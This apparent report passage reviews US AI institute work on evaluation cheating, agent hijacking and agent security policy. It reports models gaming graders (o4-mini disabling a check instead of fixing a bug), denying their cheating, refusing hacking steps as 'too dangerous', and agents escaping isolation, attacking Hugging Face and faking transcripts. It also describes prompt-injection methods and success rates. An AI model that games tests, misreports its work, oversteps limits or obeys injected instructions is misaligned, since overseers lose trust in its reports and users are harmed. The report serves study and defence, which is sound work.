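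Adopting tools first is hard because an attacker can use a flaw immediately, while a defender has to write a patch and get every customer to install it. That can take months, as it did with Log4j, even when someone finds the flaw quickly. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) takes a similar view of the wider problem. AI may help overstretched security teams find and repair flaws, but organisations will need new incentives and better coordination if defences are to grow as fast as the threats.

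### Testing, labels and agents

Hamin and Scott asked governments to write testing standards that follow the stages of an attack and distinguish skilled users from unskilled ones. Testers would examine a model with and without its safeguards, and as part of an agent, a point Hamin had already made in the 2023 comment for the Atlantic Council. Developments since then support testing models together with their tools, because a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that runs code can pose very different risks even with the same model.

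If models became much more dangerous, lawmakers could require tests before release. Hamin and Scott's example was the Food and Drug Administration, which makes medical device manufacturers show that they have managed cybersecurity risks before selling a product. They also wanted the law to help independent researchers get access to models. When a company chooses its own auditors, an auditor who publishes bad results may not be invited back. The institute's agreements with developers were still voluntary in autumn 2026.

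Hamin and Scott told policymakers to presume, until developers prove otherwise, that safeguards hardly reduce a model's risk. Their experiment only partly supports this. Participants often got around a refusal by rephrasing the question, but refusals hindered beginners who asked broad questions about how to proceed. A safeguard may therefore stop some novices but barely slow an expert, and testing the two groups separately would show this.

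Hamin and Scott wanted more research on three ways to deal with faked voices and images: software that detects AI content, hidden marks that AI companies add to it, and certificates that show where genuine content came from. Detection was inaccurate, researchers had broken the marks, and certificates would need support from cameras, editing programs and websites. A tax on AI companies could pay for some of the research. For autonomous agents, they proposed international norms for cyber weapons and asked whether the model's developer, the maker of the agent software or the user should pay when an agent causes harm.

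### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it. Hamin and Scott defended this practice. Open models let outside researchers study AI and let small companies build on it cheaply, but users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do. Security researchers have long published tools that help both attackers and defenders, and Hamin and Scott wanted AI rules to allow the same openness unless there was evidence of a "step-change" in how much models help hackers. They proposed requiring tests for the most capable models, open or not, and said public money could help open developers pay for them.

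Hamin and Scott were suspicious of large companies that called an advanced model safe to sell through their own service but too dangerous for a competitor to give away. If users can get around a company's safeguards, its closed model may not be much safer, so Hamin and Scott wanted companies to prove that their protections work. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, was less dismissive in its report on open weights. It treated automated discovery of software flaws as part of one of two public safety risks, and thought the protections available to closed models might make them significantly safer, though it acknowledged that little was known about how well different safeguards work.

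The condition matters more now than it did in 2024. Agents that find unknown flaws and break into a real company's systems are strong evidence of a step-change, at least for the leading models, so Hamin and Scott's test no longer clearly supports releasing the weights of models that capable. The National Academies list controlling access to leading models among the measures that might give defenders more time. Governments also have commercial reasons to restrict open models. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist to protect investment in American AI, while Beijing was considering limiting exports of Chinese models.

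## What has Hamin worked on at the government's AI institute?

At the institute, Hamin has worked directly on AI tests, whereas the 2024 papers on hacking relied mostly on tests that other people had run. Hamin's publications there cover agents that cheat on tests and agents that obey an attacker, and the latest summarises public comments on agent security.

### Cheating on tests

A test of an AI agent usually ends with a program checking the result. If the task is to repair a bug, the program runs the repaired code and looks for errors. It does not check how the agent got the code to pass, and an agent with a command line and an internet connection has many ways to do that.

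In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman published examples of AI models cheating in the institute's past tests. By their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works, solving it in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

They describe two types. In "solution contamination", the agent finds information that gives away the answer and that it would not have in real life. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up next year's version of the program. In "grader gaming", the agent satisfies the checking program without doing the task. In one case, a bug was making a check inside a program fail, and OpenAI's o4-mini model passed by switching off the check instead of fixing the bug.

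The institute had too many transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did, for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the tool its staff built to review them. Three AI models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that test and the intended solution. Each model flags possible cheating with a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the tool reports cases that average at least 5. People then checked every case where cheating seemed to have worked.

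| Test | Task | How models cheated | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string in a hacking puzzle | Looked up the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Removed checks or wrote code just to pass the tests | 0.2% |
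| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Attack a server through a specified flaw | Crashed the server another way | 4.8% |

These rates are minimums, because the tool may have missed cases. They also combine several models, which can hide one model's higher rate. According to CAISI, o4-mini was the only one of five models that wrote code just to pass the SWE-bench tests. It did so on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1 percent of its runs, but the combined rate for all five models is 0.2 percent. The CVE-Bench rate comes from only 15 tasks. Several models found the same loopholes in a few of them, so the high rate may reflect badly built tasks more than a tendency to cheat.

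Failed attempts were much more common. Every model in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench string at least once, and none guessed correctly.

Hamin and Edelman judge cheating by what the evaluator intended, whatever the model may have understood. The reason is clear from CVE-Bench, where the institute had not told models that they had to use the specified flaw, so a model that crashed the server another way broke no rule. But anyone reading its score would think it could exploit the flaw, which it had not shown. CAISI's *Background* adds that loopholes are unfair to models that keep to the spirit of the instructions, since those models score lower than models that don't.

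This definition does not distinguish an honest misunderstanding from a deliberate breach of a clear rule. The difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing an agent to handle their company's accounts, and the institute accepts that the distinction is a separate and important issue. The definition also requires evaluators to know what they intended. The institute discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and the test's documentation was unclear about which was right.

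Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review transcripts, using AI for much of the reading, and that they close loopholes and state the rules clearly. They also want test designers to specify what agents may use in each test, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the institute changed its tests. Agents now do coding tests offline. In hacking tests, they may install software and visit approved websites, because many had used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. A complete ban on internet access would be easier to enforce, but it could make a model look less capable than it would be in real use. For CVE-Bench, the institute also told models that they must use the specified flaw. It relaxed a rule that had seemed to stop them from downloading the target's source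 code, since human researchers often do this.

The short post names Hamin and Edelman in its byline, while the longer supporting pages have no byline and describe the work as the institute's. It is fair to credit the two with the definition and the recommendations, but not with building the tool or running the tests alone.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, turned this kind of review into a general procedure. Hamin is the third of 20 authors and the only one from the institute. In their worked example, models did unexpectedly badly on hacking puzzles. The transcripts showed that some had refused to take important steps, often calling them "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed some refusals, so the researchers needed a better method. Reading transcripts can reveal scores that are too low as well as too high. CAISI's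 *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* confirms that the paper used lessons from the work on cheating. Those lessons were probably Hamin's main contribution.

### Cheating since 2025

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. The five models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That rate isn't comparable to the 0.3 percent for Cybench, because UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to break a rule or go beyond the task, even if it fails, while Hamin and Edelman's rates include only successful cheating.

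When the British researchers also asked the models about what they had done, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often. In an earlier experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, which the American institute cites, more capable models generally cheated more, but those researchers had made the tasks impossible. That difference may matter, because a capable model can often solve an ordinary task honestly.

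Impossible tasks also led to the most alarming cases. One British test was accidentally unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside website to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a similar origin for the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, and some of its tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but assumed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject those answers. METR believes OpenAI had no such check. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring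 worked.

In Hamin and Edelman's terms this was grader gaming, but their examples involve one agent taking a shortcut in one task, with no outside victim. The incident also exposes a weakness in their first recommendation. The agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found faked entries, all on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. An evaluator who relies on transcripts must store them where the agent cannot change them. METR's figures are approximate because its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

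### Agent hijacking

An agent receives its user's requests and the material it reads, such as emails, as a single stream of words. Current models cannot reliably separate the two, so instructions hidden in the material can hijack the agent. The attacker does not need the user's password because the agent already has access.

In January 2025 the institute tested how well an agent resisted such attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* is signed only by "Technical Staff", so there is no basis for crediting Hamin. The staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and accounts developed at ETH Zurich, to attack an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. Staff and British colleagues then wrote new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had not used while writing them. The best new attack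 worked 81 percent of the time, so the 11 percent figure showed only that the model resisted known attacks.

The staff also looked at five things an attacker might make the agent do, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On a single try, the attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When the staff tried each one 25 times, the average rose to 80 percent.

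That is much lower than it would be if every try had an independent 57 percent chance of success. Each try would then fail 43 percent of the time, so the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and nearly every attack would eventually succeed.

The result was only 80 percent because 57 percent is an average of very different rates. Even an attack that works one time in ten has a 93 percent chance of working at least once in 25 tries, so some attacks must almost never work for the average to stay at 80 percent. If four of the five attacks always worked eventually and the fifth never did, the average would be 80 percent. Success may also depend on the user's task, since an attack might work while the agent is booking a meeting but always fail while it is searching for a file.

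A single average is therefore a poor measure of risk. An attacker who can retry easily will eventually succeed where the odds are moderate, but gains little where they are close to zero. The attacks also differ in how much harm they could do. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often worked and could let an attacker do many other things. Stealing the files and demanding a ransom worked less often but would be very serious.

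### The red-teaming competition

A small team can try only a limited number of attacks, so the company Gray Swan AI held a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

Participants had to hide the attack as well as make it work. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who controls the text of one marketing email, has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model judged whether the agent's reply revealed the attack.

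Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability did not explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but Kimi K2's rate was 4.8 percent.

The 81 percent from January 2025 is the success rate of the best attack a team could write, while the competition's lower rates include every failed draft, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it only if it looked promising. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted for judging, about 13 percent succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

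However, participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that most real attackers lack. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent, not as an estimate of how often people will attack agents in practice. But even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of emails and web pages a day.

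The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that beating a well-defended model means exploiting something basic in how all these models follow instructions. That is plausible, but 44 attacks is a small sample, and the scenarios they came from may have been easier to attack, since even the strongest model had failed in them.

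One family of nearly identical attacks, all from the same participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a company cannot protect itself just by choosing a better model. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences in the surrounding system, such as limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part that decides what to do next.

The paper's authors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so some were comparing their own employers' products. AI companies also helped sponsor the competition. Google, whose model came last, had no employees among the authors. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes it harder to explain the ranking by favouritism.

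Hamin is one of 31 authors. The 22 from outside Gray Swan are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much Hamin contributed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the institute contributed to the methods of analysis and would receive the data. Hamin, Edelman and their colleague Neil Perry therefore probably worked on how to interpret the attacks, and there is no sign that they ran the competition.

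### Public comments on agent security

The institute asked the public about agent security in January 2026 and took comments until 9 March. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. It excluded ordinary chatbots and people's use of agents to commit cyberattacks. The institute asked about hijacking, hidden weaknesses planted in models, and models that cause harm without an attacker because they pursue the wrong goal, a problem closely related to cheating.

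The questions fell into five groups:

- which threats are specific to agents, how they are changing and whether they discourage people from using agents;
- which protections work, including changes to the model, limits on its tools and human approval for important actions;
- how to assess an agent's security and detect an attack after release, and what model developers should tell the companies that build agents with their models;
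- how to restrict and monitor the places where agents act, and how to undo their mistakes;
- what research and government help would be most useful, and what other countries are doing.

The report NIST AI 800-5 summarises the answers. Jared Riggs is the first author and Hamin the second, followed by Perry, Edelman and Peter Cihon, the senior adviser who handled questions about the request. The opinions in the report are those of the people and organisations that commented, so Hamin's byline is evidence of work on the summary but not of agreement with any proposal.

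Commenters widely agreed that agents face new threats and that security worries are holding back their use. They also agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. For example, the principle of "least privilege" means giving a program only the access it needs. An agent that summarises email should be able to read messages but not send them, so that a hijacker cannot use it to send out private files. The principle is harder to apply to an agent that answers email, because it must be able to send messages. Such an agent might have to ask a person before writing to a new address.

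According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software trade group BSA said old methods also fall short because agents switch between tools, which makes fixed rules hard to enforce, and retain information over time, which gives attackers another way to exploit them. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an outside analysis of the comments by the Technology Policy Institute, found that commenters worried most about hijacking and did not think better models alone would stop it.

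Commenters disagreed about how much pressure to put on developers. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI's dangers, argued that people and businesses would adopt agents more readily once developers dealt with "deeper security and trustworthiness issues". Widespread agreement that security worries discourage adoption partly supports this argument, but it does not show that strict rules would remove those worries.

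Commenters mostly wanted government to play a supporting role by offering practical guidance, helping to share information about threats and promoting common standards. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the most common position was that NIST should add material on agents to its existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate one. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft took this view. Large companies that already follow NIST's frameworks would have less to change under that plan, which is a reason to give their support a little less weight.
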